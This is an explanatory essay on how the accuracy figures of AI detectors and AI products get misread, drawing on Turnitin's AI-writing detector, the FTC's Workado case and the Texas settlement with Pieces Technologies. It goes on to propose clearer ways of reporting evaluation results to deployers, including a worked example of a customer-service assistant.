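Turnitin, which sells plagiarism-checking software to about 16,000 institutions, added a detector for AI-written text in April 2023. The detector splits a paper into overlapping passages of a few hundred words and scores each passage. A sentence's score is a weighted average of the scores of the passages that contain it. The detector highlights sentences whose score passes a threshold and labels the whole paper AI-generated if the highlighted sentences make up more than 20% of it.

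Around the launch of Turnitin's AI-writing detector, Annie Chechitelli, the company's chief product officer, told EdWeek Market Brief that it kept its false-positive rate below 1% by flagging text only when it was "98 percent sure" that AI had written it (*Turnitin Latest Company to Debut AI-Writing Detection Tool*). These figures are easy to confuse. The 1% is the share of human-written papers that are wrongly flagged, whereas the 98% describes how sure Turnitin was about the text it flagged. Chechitelli also wrote in *Understanding false positives within our AI writing detection capabilities* that "if we say there's AI writing, we're very sure there is". A teacher could reasonably conclude that a flag was close to proof, although Chechitelli told EdWeek that nobody should treat the result as a definitive answer.

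Seven weeks after launching its AI-writing detector, Turnitin (2023) reported that real use was giving different results from its laboratory tests. The company ran the detector on 800,000 papers written before ChatGPT existed and found more false positives among papers scored as less than 20% AI-written. It added an asterisk to those scores and raised the minimum paper length from 150 to 300 words. For papers that scored above 20%, it gave a document-level false-positive rate of less than 1%, meaning that the detector flags fewer than 1 in 100 human-written papers. Turnitin also said that educators found the figures hard to interpret, but did not say what they misunderstood.

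### The 4% sentence rate

The same post gave a sentence-level false-positive rate of about 4% and explained it in two incompatible ways. It first described this as the likelihood that the detector highlights a sentence "when it is human-written", which is the share of human-written sentences that get highlighted. It then said that a highlighted sentence "may be human-written 4 times for every 100 highlighted sentences", which is the share of highlighted sentences that are human-written.

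Turnitin's 4% is the share of highlighted sentences that were written by humans. The May post repeats that explanation in its advice to educators, and so does Chechitelli in *Understanding the false positive rate for sentences of our AI writing detection*. The figure implies a predictive value of 96%. Turnitin called it a false-positive rate, which is not the usual sense of the term, but used the term correctly for whole documents.

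Turnitin (2024), a white paper, gives a sentence-level false-positive rate of 0.42% for the original model, about a tenth of the earlier figure. The company measured the new rate on 719,877 student papers from before 2019. People wrote every sentence in them, so every highlighted sentence was a mistake, and the 0.42% can only be the share of human sentences that the detector highlighted.

The 0.42% and 4% figures can both be right. Suppose AI wrote 10,000 of 100,000 sentences. According to the white paper, the original model caught 91.22% of AI-written sentences, so it would highlight 9,122 of these. It would also highlight 0.42% of the 90,000 human sentences, or 378. Of the 9,500 highlighted sentences, 4.0% would be human. The match with Turnitin's 4% may be a coincidence, because Turnitin's posts don't explain how it calculated that figure. If AI had written only 1,000 of the 100,000 sentences,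 the same detector would highlight 912 of those and 416 human ones, so 31% of the highlighted sentences would be human.

Most of the wrongly highlighted sentences were also close to AI-written text. According to the May post, 54% were right next to it, and only 10% were nowhere near any. The scoring method probably explains this, since a human sentence beside an AI-written one appears in many of the same passages.

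Turnitin's name for the figure caused confusion outside the company. The ABA Journal's *AI detection tools might not be the answer just yet* reports that Turnitin acknowledged a 4% sentence-level false-positive rate, right after describing a study in which another detector flagged human-written text about 7% of the time. A reader would assume the two figures measure the same thing. Turnitin's detector would then highlight about two sentences in a human-written 50-sentence essay, whereas the white paper's rate implies about one sentence in every five such essays.

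### Flags in 10,000 papers

A teacher with a flagged paper needs the detector's predictive value for whole documents, which is the share of flagged papers that AI wrote. That share depends on how many of all the papers AI wrote. The University of Melbourne's *Turnitin’s AI writing detection tool* cites an August 2023 Turnitin white paper in which the detector flagged 84.2% of AI-written documents and 0.7% of human-written ones. The table applies these rates to 10,000 papers.

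| Share of papers written by AI | AI-written papers flagged | Human-written papers flagged | Share of flags that are right |
|---|---|---|---|
| 30% | 2,526 | 49 | 98% |
| 10% | 842 | 63 | 93% |
| 1% | 84 | 69 | 55% |

Chechitelli's claim to be "98 percent sure" would have been correct for whole papers only if AI had written about 29% of them. In a seminar where almost nobody uses AI, nearly half of the flagged students would be innocent, even though the detector flags only 7 of every 1,000 honest papers.

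Turnitin reported that by mid-May 2023 it had processed 38.5 million papers across all its customers, and that 9.6% of them scored above 20%. As a rough estimate, if the rates that Melbourne reports held in use, AI had written about 10.7% of all the papers, and about 93% of the flags were right. The other flags, about 240,000, would be on human-written papers. Some of the AI writing was legitimate, because the count includes assignments where teachers allowed it.

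The detection and false-positive rates vary with the test. The original model detected only 39.7% of papers written by GPT-4, according to the 2024 white paper. It wrongly flagged 1.3% to 1.35% of about 9,000 documents by native and non-native English writers, nearly twice the rate in the archive of student papers. With a detection rate of 39.7% and a false-positive rate of 1.3%, 77% of flags would be correct if AI wrote 10% of the papers, and 24% if it wrote 1%.

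Turnitin's newer model, introduced in December 2023, did better. It flagged 0.51% of the older human-written papers and caught 91.18% of the documents in the main test set. With those results, 95% of its flags would be correct at a base rate of 10%, and 64% at a base rate of 1%. It caught 76.8% of the GPT-4 papers. The white paper covers no language models newer than GPT-4, Llama 2 and Gemini Pro 1.0, so it is a poor guide to how well the detector works on the models students use in 2026.

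The white paper also explains why Turnitin doesn't report accuracy. If people wrote 99 of 100 papers, a program that labeled every paper human would be 99% accurate but would miss the one written by AI. Turnitin was right to reject accuracy as a measure, but a teacher can't tell from the rates it publishes instead how likely a flag is to be right.

A low rate per paper can also add up over a degree. If every honest paper had a 0.7% chance of a flag, a student who wrote 40 papers would have about a 24% chance of being falsely flagged at least once. But the chance probably varies between students. The University of Melbourne warns that routine or formulaic writing may raise the risk. If so, fewer students would get false flags, but some would get several. A teacher might then mistake a second flag for independent confirmation of the first.

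### What universities did with the figures

Vanderbilt University switched off Turnitin's AI detector in August 2023. In its *Guidance on AI Detection and Why We’re Disabling Turnitin’s AI Detector* (2023), the university applied the 1% false positive rate to the 75,000 papers it had submitted to Turnitin in 2022, and concluded that the detector could have wrongly labelled about 750 of them as AI-written.

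The university used the rate correctly. ChatGPT came out only at the end of November 2022, so people had written nearly all of those papers, and 1% was the upper limit Turnitin claimed. With the 0.7% figure, the number of possible false accusations would be about 525. The calculation doesn't give the chance that a flag is wrong. Vanderbilt had other reasons too. Turnitin had given customers less than 24 hours' notice and no way to turn the detector off, and hadn't explained how the detector worked. The guidance also cites evidence that AI detectors are more likely to flag people who aren't native English speakers, though Turnitin's later tests of its own detector found no significant difference between the two groups.

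The University of Melbourne had similar figures and kept the detector. Its staff can't allege misconduct based on a high score alone. They need other evidence, such as invented references or a marked change from the student's earlier work. A rule like this makes the predictive value of a flag less important, as long as staff look for the other evidence with an open mind.

Washington State University cancelled its contract for Turnitin's AI detector in February 2026. In *Cancellation of Turnitin AI Detection software and the Use of AI Detectors*, Davis (2026) told instructors that the cancellation brought the university into line with other research universities, including Berkeley and Colorado State, that had banned the detector's use in misconduct cases. None of these three decisions depended on mistaking the detector's average accuracy for the reliability of a single flag.

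### Newby v. Adelphi University

A court case over a Turnitin score comes closer to showing such a mistake. In November 2024 Orion Newby, a first-year student at Adelphi University in New York, submitted a history essay he had written with a tutor's help. Turnitin gave it a score of 100%. The professor gave the essay a zero, reported that AI had produced it, and recommended a three-hour course on academic integrity. Newby denied using AI to write it and submitted results his parents had obtained from two other detectors, both of which gave a 0% chance that AI had written it. Adelphi found him responsible, ordered him to attend a plagiarism workshop, and rejected his appeal.

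In January 2026 a state judge annulled the finding and ordered Adelphi to clear Newby's record, calling the university's decision "without valid basis and devoid of reason" (*Matter of Newby v Adelphi Univ*, Marber 2026). The judge relied mainly on an email in which the professor encouraged Newby to contest the finding and said he had expected the integrity office to reach its own decision. The judge also found that Adelphi hadn't allowed Newby an adviser, had ignored the results from the other detectors, and had let the same official issue the decision and rule on the appeal.

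The ruling includes no error rate for any detector, and the court didn't decide whether Turnitin is accurate or who wrote the essay. CBS News' *Adelphi student Orion Newby sues over AI plagiarism accusation and wins* reports that the court found Newby hadn't used AI to cheat, which goes further than the ruling.

A score of 100% means that the detector attributes all of the text to AI, but it is easily misread as complete certainty. The published error rates don't show how often human-written essays score 100%, because they group together all papers that score above 20%. Human-written essays presumably score 100% less often than they score just above 20%, so a 100% score should be stronger evidence of AI writing than an ordinary flag.

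The professor may have made this mistake, but the record doesn't prove it. According to Newsday, Adelphi told the court that the professor had also considered the essay's content and drawn on ten years of grading papers. The university called Turnitin "reliable, accurate and an important tool", but that doesn't show how likely it thought a single score was to be right. Newby's evidence had the same weakness, since a 0% result from a detector with an unknown miss rate doesn't prove that a person wrote the essay.

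### Workado and the "98 percent" claim

Workado, an Arizona company formerly called Content at Scale AI, advertised its AI Content Detector as 98% accurate. In April 2025 the Federal Trade Commission, the US consumer protection agency, accused the company of making a false, misleading or unsupported claim. The agency said independent testing had found the detector 53% accurate on general-purpose text.

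The FTC alleged that Workado's AI detector was poorly suited to the text its customers submitted. Workado said it had developed the detector using blog posts, Wikipedia entries and other varied material. According to Inside Global Tech's *AI Content Detection Company Settles FTC Allegations of Misrepresentations* (2025), the FTC alleged in its complaint that Workado had trained it only on academic abstracts and text from ChatGPT. Customers mostly wanted to check marketing copy. It isn't clear that the detector reached the claimed 98% even on academic writing, because the FTC's documents don't give the figure's source.

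The 53% figure is also ambiguous. The announcement describes it as the accuracy rate on general-purpose content, and an FTC director said the detector did "no better than a coin toss". But the FTC's *Workado, LLC, f/k/a Content at Scale AI; Analysis of Proposed Consent Order* (2025) says the detector correctly classified about 53% of non-academic *AI-generated* text. That would make it a detection rate, which can't be compared with a coin toss unless the false-positive rate is known.

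Suppose AI wrote 500 of 1,000 texts, and a detector flags 53% of the AI-written texts and 1% of the human-written ones. It would flag 265 AI-written texts and 5 human-written ones, so its overall accuracy would be 76%, and 98% of its flags would be right. If it instead flagged half of the human-written texts, both figures would fall to just over 51%. Workado's claim would be badly wrong in either case, but a customer would have good reason to trust a flag in the first case and almost none in the second.

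The FTC made its order final in August 2025. Workado neither admitted nor denied the allegations. Under the FTC's *Decision and Order*, it can't make claims about how well its detectors work unless it has competent and reliable evidence for them. It has to keep the following records, among others:

- the test data, including how many examples of each kind of text it contained
- any steps taken to stop training data from overlapping with test data
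- the reasons why the test data suit the product's expected uses
- statistical analyses such as confusion matrices, which count right and wrong results separately for each kind of text

Readers could use these records to answer most of the open questions about the "98 percent" claim, but the order doesn't require Workado to publish them. The FTC's analysis of the proposed order described a duty to post a statement of the evidence on the company's website, but the final order has no such provision. Two advocacy groups, the Electronic Privacy Information Center and the Center for AI and Digital Policy, asked the FTC to require third-party testing. The FTC declined, saying that the order already dealt adequately with the alleged conduct.

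Workado also had to email its customers about the settlement. The required email states that the company claimed 98% accuracy and that, according to the FTC, it lacked proof, but doesn't mention the 53% figure. A customer who had rejected a freelancer's article because of a flag would learn that the accuracy claim was unsupported, but not how often the flags were wrong.

In this case, even a customer who understood that 98% was an average would have been misled into expecting far too much if that average was false for marketing copy.

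### Pieces Technologies and one error in 100,000

Pieces Technologies, a company in Dallas, sells AI software that summarises patients' conditions and treatment for hospital staff. It advertised a very low rate of "hallucinations", meaning false or misleading statements by an AI system. According to Healthcare Dive, the company put the rate of "critical" hallucinations below 0.001% and the rate of "severe" ones below 1 in 100,000, which is the same limit. In September 2024 Texas announced a settlement over these claims, which its attorney general had investigated under the state's consumer protection law.

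The Texas Attorney General's *Attorney General Ken Paxton Reaches Settlement in First-of-its-Kind Healthcare Generative AI Investigation* (2024) says the investigation found the company's accuracy figures were "likely inaccurate" and "may have deceived" hospitals. At least four large Texas hospitals were using the product. The announcement doesn't give a measured error rate to compare with the company's claim, whereas the FTC did in its Workado case.

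Pieces denied any wrongdoing and stood by its figure. According to Legal Newsline's *AI company disputes AG Paxton's press release over agreement* (2024), the company said that the agreement never mentions the safety of its products and that there is no evidence of any danger to the public. It also said that it had spent several years building its own system for classifying hallucinations in hospital summaries by severity because the industry has no standard one.

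A company spokesperson told Healthcare Dive that the system picks summaries at random, and a second AI checks them against the medical record and flags any that may contain a severe hallucination. A physician then reviews the flagged summaries. Random selection is a good start, but if physicians see only flagged summaries, the method misses every severe error that the second AI overlooks. If the second AI catches half of the severe errors, the true rate is twice the measured rate.

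It is also unclear from the public accounts whether the rate is per summary or per statement within a summary. Fierce Healthcare's *Texas attorney general, Pieces Technologies settle allegations of inaccurate generative AI advertising* reports that the product had generated more than 5.4 million summaries. At one severe error per 100,000 summaries, about 54 summaries would contain one. If the rate applied to statements and each summary had 20, there would be about 1,080 severe errors. In either case, a nurse would be wrong to read the rate as the chance that a summary contains an error, because it excludes every error the company classed as less than severe.

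### How many checks a rate of 1 in 100,000 needs

Even a perfect checker would have to examine a very large number of summaries to support the company's claim. Suppose a hospital checks n summaries and finds no severe errors. If the true rate is r and errors are independent, the chance of finding none is

(1 − r)ⁿ ≈ e^(−rn)

This chance falls to 5% when rn is about 3. A true rate above 3 ÷ n would therefore produce a clean result less than 5% of the time, so 3 ÷ n is the upper 95% limit on the rate. Statisticians call this the *rule of three*. *Probability of adverse events that have not yet occurred* (Eypasch, Lefering and colleagues, 1995) recommended it to surgeons who might conclude that a complication never happens because they had not yet seen it.

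| Summaries checked, with no severe error | Highest rate consistent with the result at 95% confidence |
|---|---|
| 1,000 | 300 in 100,000 |
| 10,000 | 30 in 100,000 |
| 100,000 | 3 in 100,000 |
| 300,000 | 1 in 100,000 |

To support a claim that severe errors occur in fewer than 1 in 100,000 summaries, a company would need to check about 300,000 summaries and find none. Checking 100,000 is not enough, because a system with a rate of exactly 1 in 100,000 would produce no severe errors in 37% of samples that size. If the company found one severe error, it would need to check about 474,000 summaries in total.

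A physician would need 10,000 hours, or about five years of full-time work, to do 300,000 reviews at two minutes each. An AI that screens the summaries first would save most of that time, but someone would have to measure what share of severe errors it catches, for example by planting known errors in some summaries. If it catches 80%, the number of clean results needed rises to 375,000.

Pieces had generated 5.4 million summaries, more than enough for a test of 300,000, but the public accounts don't say how many it checked. A single hospital would find it much harder to test the claim on its own patients. If it produced 200 summaries a day and checked them all, the test would take about four years, and the supplier would probably have updated the software several times by then. If the hospital checked too few summaries, the claim could still be true, but the hospital would have no good reason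 to rely on such an exact figure.

### The terms of the Texas settlement

When Pieces advertises a measurement of its AI's output, the agreement requires it to disclose what the measurement means and how the company calculated it, but doesn't require any particular test. Orrick's *Texas Attorney General Reaches Novel Generative AI Settlement* (2024) quotes the disclosure requirement. These disclosures should reveal what the 1 in 100,000 figure counts, what makes an error severe, and how many summaries the company checked. WilmerHale's *Texas Attorney General’s Office Reaches Settlement with AI Company Over Deceptive Claims* (2024) notes that Pieces can instead hire an independent auditor whose findings support the advertised figures. If Pieces chose that option, a hospital might get a better-supported number but no explanation of what it counts.

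Pieces must also give customers documentation of the product's intended purpose, its known limitations and the misuses that could make errors more likely. Law360's *Takeaways From Texas AG's Novel AI Health Settlement* (2024) notes that the state imposed no financial penalty. Rangel's *Novel Settlement Reached in Generative AI Deceptive Trade Practices Healthcare Investigation* (2024) reports that the obligations run through 2029.

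### Limits of case records

These cases are on record because somebody complained, sued or investigated. Turnitin's original and updated detectors had processed more than 250 million papers by June 2024, but there would be no court ruling when a teacher sensibly ignored a doubtful flag, or when a student accepted a false accusation and took the course. The cases are therefore examples of how an accuracy figure might mislead people, and can't be used to estimate how often that happens.

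Settlements are weak evidence about what buyers believed. A company may settle to avoid the cost of a trial, and both Workado and Pieces settled without admitting they had broken the law. The FTC's case depended on whether Workado could support its claim, so the agency didn't need to find out what any customer thought "98 percent" meant. In the Texas case, WilmerHale writes that the accuracy claims led four hospitals to share patient data with Pieces, but the attorney general said only that the claims may have deceived hospitals. The hospitals could have chosen the product because of its price, a test on their own wards or a colleague's recommendation.

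Internal purchasing documents would be better evidence. If a hospital's file listed "fewer than one wrong summary in 100,000" as a reason for buying the software, it would show that someone had mistaken a rate of severe errors for a rate of all errors. None of the public accounts of these cases quotes such a document.

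## How to report evaluation results to deployers

Many of the misreadings described in earlier sections start when a report omits a figure, such as a detector's predictive value or a separate rate for one kind of question. Suppliers could often provide these figures with little extra work, because they already have the mark for each test question. But they have little reason to do so, either by custom or by law.

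### What evaluation reports contain now

*Measuring what Matters* reviewed 445 benchmarks from papers at leading conferences between 2018 and 2024. About 61% tested an ability with several parts, such as recognising what a user wants and producing output in the right format. The reviewers advise benchmark creators to measure each part separately, include reworded questions and analyse the errors. Only 16% of the papers used uncertainty estimates or statistical tests, and only 17% chose any of their questions at random from a defined range. Reusing convenient questions can mislead. For example, exams that ban calculators use numbers that keep the arithmetic easy, so a good score on them doesn't predict how a model will handle larger numbers.

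Leaderboards and developers' model cards typically give only a model name, a benchmark name and a score, which hides any difference in performance between, say, the algebra and geometry questions in a mathematics test. *Evaluation Cards* (Reuel, Chim and colleagues, 2026) collected about 102,000 published results for 5,816 models. About 96.5% of these results lacked at least one basic setting that someone else would need to rerun the test. When a developer and an outside evaluator had both reported results for the same model on the same benchmark, developers gave none of these settings and outside evaluators gave about 17% of them.

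An evaluation setting can affect the score more than the choice of model does. *Benchmark Scores Are Pipeline-Dependent* (Berriche, Shalby and colleagues, 2026) audited eight cybersecurity benchmarks and found one that cut off a model's output at the first line break. Qwen3.6 produced a line break while it was still reasoning, so the benchmark recorded empty answers. Letting the model finish raised its score by 85.9 percentage points. A deployer who saw only the low score might have rejected the model because of a fault in the test.

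### What laws and guidance require

The EU's AI Act sets binding accuracy requirements, but only for high-risk systems. Article 15 requires these systems to reach an appropriate level of accuracy and perform consistently throughout their lifetime. Article 13 requires suppliers to disclose more than average results only for particular groups of people. Neither article explicitly requires results for different kinds of question, levels of confidence or repeated attempts. The EU has postponed these requirements until at least December 2027. Ordinary customer-service chatbots probably won't count as high-risk, so the requirements wouldn't apply to their suppliers.

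In the United States, NIST's guidance is voluntary. Amironesei and Dunietz (2026) drafted templates for NIST that developers could use to describe their models, published in *Guidance and Templates for Public-Facing AI Documentation*. The default version recommends reporting benchmark results, but makes results for separate groups, tests under changed conditions and confidence intervals optional. It also recommends disclosing any limits found in testing that users might not expect. The templates cover models, not complete systems, so a shop that buys a chatbot with a search tool and filters might get documentation for only the model.

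NIST published a separate draft on benchmark evaluations in January 2026, mainly for technical staff. Researchers at Princeton University quote its advice to "consider reporting both aggregate statistics and item-level results", meaning the score for each question. They asked NIST to add the variation between runs, the effect of rewording and the severity of errors. Item-level results would be especially useful to deployers, who could group the questions to match their own work. The best-practice document from the international measurement network NAAIMES (2026) does not cover how to interpret results.

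### When a report is enough for a decision

Mansouri and Arai (2026), in *Deployment-complete benchmarking*, propose a way to check whether a report supports a particular decision. If two systems could have identical reported results and still call for different decisions, the report lacks something the deployer needs. Let E(s) be the reported results for system s, and D(s) the right decision about that system. The report is complete for the decision if, for every pair of systems s and t,

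if E(s) = E(t), then D(s) = D(t)

For example, blocking a fixed list of questions would make model A from the earlier sections safe, but not model B. Deployers can use the models' success rates over five attempts, which differ, to decide whether to do this, but they can't use the shared accuracy of 90% or anything calculated from that score alone.

Whether a report is complete depends on the decision it is used for. The 90% accuracy figure is enough for a manager who only needs to budget for wrong answers on the same mix of questions. Mansouri and Arai therefore want a report to specify the decision it is meant to support, the share of cases in which the evidence settles that decision, and what it would take to settle the rest.

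They tried the idea on chemical compounds, materials, images of digits and artificial data, but not on language models. In one experiment, they grouped compounds that had identical results on seven toxicity tests and checked whether each group also had a single result on an eighth. 97.9% of the evidence was in groups with mixed results on the eighth test. However, assuming that each compound matched the majority of its group gave the wrong result for only 1.19% of compounds. Running the eighth test on nearly all the compounds cut the error rate to 0.027%, but this was worth doing only if the test cost less than about 1.2% of the cost of a wrong decision.

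The missing information mattered much more for materials. Mansouri and Arai used predictions of one physical property to make decisions that depended on another, and 20.3% of the decisions were wrong. Measuring the second property in doubtful cases reduced this to 0.128%, and was worthwhile if it cost no more than about a fifth as much as a wrong decision.

These results suggest that strict completeness is too demanding a standard for buying software, since almost any report leaves some decision open. But the idea behind it is still useful, and a buyer can apply it without mathematics by asking a supplier to describe an unsuitable system that would produce the same report. If the supplier can easily think of one, the buyer knows which figure to ask for next.

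### Fact boxes for medicines

The closest tested precedent for a better report is the drug facts box, a one-page summary of who a medicine is for and how often people had each benefit and side effect with and without it. Lisa Schwartz, Steven Woloshin and Gilbert Welch published two randomised trials of the box in 2009, with about 450 American adults in total. Everyone saw advertisements for two real drugs, with the usual page of small print for the control group and the box for the other group.

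In the trial of heartburn drugs, 70% of the people who saw the boxes recognised that one drug was much more effective, compared with 8% of the control group. When asked which drug they would take, 68% of the people who saw the boxes chose the better one, compared with 31% of the control group. In the other trial, on drugs that prevent heart disease and strokes, 72% of the people who saw the boxes correctly gave the size of one drug's benefit, compared with 9% of the control group. Most of the control group greatly overestimated it.

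The trials are good evidence that members of the public can use a short table of outcomes to compare two products. But the small print was a weak baseline, and choosing between two drugs is more like choosing between two AI systems than like judging one answer. The figures in the tables also came from clinical trials that a regulator had reviewed, while an AI supplier usually tests its own product.

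### A one-page report on a customer-service assistant

Suppose a company sells an assistant to online shops that answers customers' questions and flags refund requests that look fraudulent. The company tests it on 2,000 questions, with 1,000 about delivery, 500 about returns, 300 about billing and 200 about account changes. The assistant gets 1,800 right, so the company could advertise 90% accuracy. The table shows what it could publish instead, with 95% margins of error in brackets.

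The last column gives the evidence for each line. "Tested on readers" means experiments have found that people do better with this kind of information. "Theory only" means the figure can change what a well-informed deployer should do, but nobody seems to have tested whether readers use it properly. "Untested" means the reason for including the line is common sense.

| Line | Invented results | Evidence |
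|---|---|---|
| What was tested, and for which decision | The assistant as sold, with its search tool and filters, on a random sample of customers' messages to two British clothes shops from March to May 2026. For deciding which questions it can answer without staff | Theory only |
| Right answers per 1,000 questions | Delivery 970 (957–979), returns 900 (871–923), billing 800 (751–841), account changes 700 (633–759) | Tested on readers in a related form |
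| Refund requests flagged as fraud | 278 of 10,000, of which 80 were fraudulent (full counts below) | Tested on readers |
| Wrong answers per 1,000 questions if staff take the doubtful ones | None referred: 100 wrong. 200 referred: 28 wrong. 450 referred: 5 wrong | Theory only |
| The same question in five wordings | Of 500 questions, 405 right in every wording, 75 in some and 20 in none | Theory only |
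| Harm from the 100 wrong answers per 1,000 | 60 minor (customers would notice 45), 34 costly (would notice 10), 6 serious (would notice 1) | Untested |
| What the figures leave out | "These counts describe groups of questions. They can't show whether a particular answer is right, and they may not hold for other customers." | Untested |

The fraud detector needs its own table, because a shop has to know what a flag means.

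| | Flagged | Not flagged | Total |
|---|---|---|---|
| Fraudulent requests | 80 | 20 | 100 |
| Honest requests | 198 | 9,702 | 9,900 |
| All requests | 278 | 9,722 | 10,000 |

Nested counts like these have stronger evidence behind them than anything else in the report, mainly from research on medical tests. But most people in those experiments still got the answer wrong, so the report should also state that 80 of the 278 flagged requests, or 29%, were fraudulent. It could add a second result for shops with more fraud. If 500 of 10,000 requests were fraudulent and the detector's rates stayed the same, it would flag 400 of those and 190 honest ones, so 68% of its flags would be right.

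The evidence for reporting right answers per 1,000 is less direct. In the experiment by Behzad and colleagues, people guessed incomes slightly better when they saw a model's accuracy for similar individuals, but they saw that figure next to each prediction rather than in a report. Writing "970 per 1,000" instead of "97%" may not matter here, because the reader doesn't have to combine the rates. Woloshin and Schwartz found in a 2011 trial that people understood the benefits and harms of drugs slightly better from percentages than from counts per 1,000.

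A shop could use the referral line to decide how many staff it needs. As with any confidence threshold, the shop should judge each setting by how many of the extra answers are wrong. Cutting referrals from 450 to 200 adds 250 answers, of which 23, or about 9%, are wrong.

The rewording line is there so that the shop doesn't rely on a successful demonstration. Even if a manager tries a question once and gets a good answer, customers who word it differently may get a bad one.

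The report needs a line about harm because a refund to the wrong person does far more damage than an incomplete description of a jumper. Princeton researchers examined full records of conversations from a simulated customer-service test and found that wrong charges and refunds were the most common kind of rule violation for every model. The report should also estimate whether customers would notice an error. A customer who gets a reply about the wrong order will write again, but one who gets the wrong deadline for a return may find out only after losing the money. The supplier would need to publish its definitions of "minor", "costly" and "serious", because otherwise it could lower the number of serious errors by relabelling them.

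The warning at the end could do harm as well as good. When Li and colleagues told people that an AI system's confidence scores were wrong, people lost trust in its correct predictions too. A shop given a vague warning might ignore the assistant's good answers about delivery. The wording above is meant to avoid this by stating what the counts do describe, but only an experiment could show whether it works.

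### Objections to the one-page report

Separate rates for small groups are noisy, as the section on probability theory showed. Even with 200 questions, the rate for account changes has a margin of error of about 6 percentage points either way. The supplier can show the margins, merge very small groups or test more questions of the rarer kinds. NIST also describes statistical models that can give narrower margins for accuracy but need extra assumptions. Using the overall 90% instead would be worse because, although it is precise, it is at least 14 points too high for account changes.

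A report with this many numbers might confuse people more than a single percentage would. Amironesei and Dunietz acknowledge that long documents can overwhelm readers, and suggest separate versions for different audiences or a layout that reveals detail in stages. Reuel and colleagues have built a similar website. It opens with a plain-language summary, including warnings such as "How this model was prompted during testing is not documented", and researchers can switch to a more detailed view. People they interviewed generally liked it, but systematic tests of how well readers use it are still to come.

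Researchers could test the one-page report in a trial like those for fact boxes. They could show half of a group of purchasing managers the 90% figure and the other half the full page, then ask which kinds of question they would let the assistant answer alone. If managers who saw the full page were no better at keeping the assistant away from account changes, the page would need fewer numbers or a different layout. Staff who handle individual messages probably need much less, perhaps only the rate for the kind of question in front of them.

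Suppliers can't know each shop's mix of questions, but with separate rates they don't have to. Suppose that out of every 1,000 questions, a furniture shop gets 300 about delivery, 200 about returns, 300 about billing and 200 about account changes. It can expect this many right answers:

0.3 × 970 + 0.2 × 900 + 0.3 × 800 + 0.2 × 700 = 851

The furniture shop should therefore plan for about 149 wrong answers per 1,000 instead of 100. This assumes the assistant answers the shop's billing questions as accurately as it answered those from the clothes shops, which the furniture shop would have to check.

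Suppliers could also choose groups that make the product look better. If this company put returns in one group and everything else in another, the assistant would score 450 out of 500 in the first and 1,350 out of 1,500 in the second. Both are 90%, so the assistant would look equally reliable on everything. Buyers can prevent this by specifying the groups in the contract before the test, or by asking for the mark on each question and regrouping the results themselves. Outside testing would help too, but Reuel and colleagues found that 98.2% of the combinations of model and benchmark they examined had results from only one party. None of the benchmarks they examined had a link to a plan registered in advance.

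Even honest suppliers can group questions in unhelpful ways. NIST analysed the results of 22 language models on GPQA-Diamond, a set of difficult science questions. Chemistry questions were particularly hard for the models, but the question writers' difficulty labels were only weakly related to each question's difficulty for the models. A shop that asks its staff to sort questions into "easy" and "hard" may therefore learn less than one that sorts them by topic.

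### A local check on a few hundred cases

The furniture shop can test the assistant on its own customers' questions before using it. A reasonable check has four steps:

1. Pick 400 recent questions at random from all the messages the assistant would have received. Staff shouldn't choose them, because people tend to remember unusual cases.
2. Put them through the complete product, with the settings and help pages that customers would get.
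3. Have two people mark each answer right or wrong without seeing the assistant's confidence, and record the severity of each error.
4. Count the results overall, by kind of question and by level of confidence, and calculate a margin for each.

The precision of an accuracy estimate depends on the number of questions. In simulations of a system with 70% accuracy, reported in a guide from the job site Indeed, the 95% interval was about 18 percentage points wide with 100 questions, 13 with 200 and 9 with 400. Doubling the number of questions narrows the interval by only about 30%.

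The table gives possible results for the furniture shop.

| What the shop counts | Result | 95% range | What it can conclude |
|---|---|---|---|
| All questions | 340 of 400 right | 81%–88% right | The advertised 90% is too high for this shop |
| Account changes | 56 of 80 right | 59%–79% right | Staff should handle these |
| High-confidence answers | 2 of 220 wrong | 0.2%–3.3% wrong | The assistant can send these alone if the shop can accept about 3% errors |
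| Serious errors | 0 of 400 | Up to 0.75% of answers | The sample is too small to rule out the supplier's rate |

The overall result of 85% matches the 851 per 1,000 that the shop calculated from the supplier's separate rates. This is some evidence that those rates also apply to furniture and that the lower average comes from the different mix of questions. This evidence isn't conclusive, because the range is 7 points wide and errors in two of the rates could cancel out.

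The last row has the most misleading result. A system with the supplier's reported rate of 6 serious errors per 1,000 answers would still have a 9% chance of producing none in 400. The upper limit of 0.75% comes from the rule of three. Smaller samples leave even more uncertainty. By a formula that Mansouri and Arai give, 50 right answers out of 50 rule out only error rates above 5.8%, so a week of trouble-free use in a quiet shop is very weak evidence that a system is reliable.

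Asking each question several times can narrow the interval without collecting more questions. In Indeed's simulation, five answers to each of 200 questions narrowed it from 13 points to 6. But the simulated system behaved almost like model B, and repeats wouldn't help with a system like model A. Indeed estimated from real benchmark questions that systems can fall almost anywhere between the two, and suggests running a small pilot to check whether repeats are worthwhile.

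The shop has to keep all the answers to one question together when it calculates the interval. Indeed recommends a method called the *bootstrap*. A program draws 200 questions at random from the sample of 200, allowing repeats, and calculates the accuracy from all the answers to those questions. It does this thousands of times, and the middle 95% of the results form the interval.

Marking only the most common of several answers would also be a mistake if customers will see just one. If a system has a 70% chance of answering each two-choice question correctly, the most common of three answers is right 78% of the time, so the check would overstate how often the shop's customers get a right answer.

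A random sample represents only the period it comes from. Questions from May won't show how the assistant handles the Christmas rush or a product that goes on sale in June. The shop can keep its 400 questions and run them again whenever the supplier updates the assistant. It should add new questions regularly and avoid sharing the set with the supplier, so that the answers don't end up in the next version's training data.
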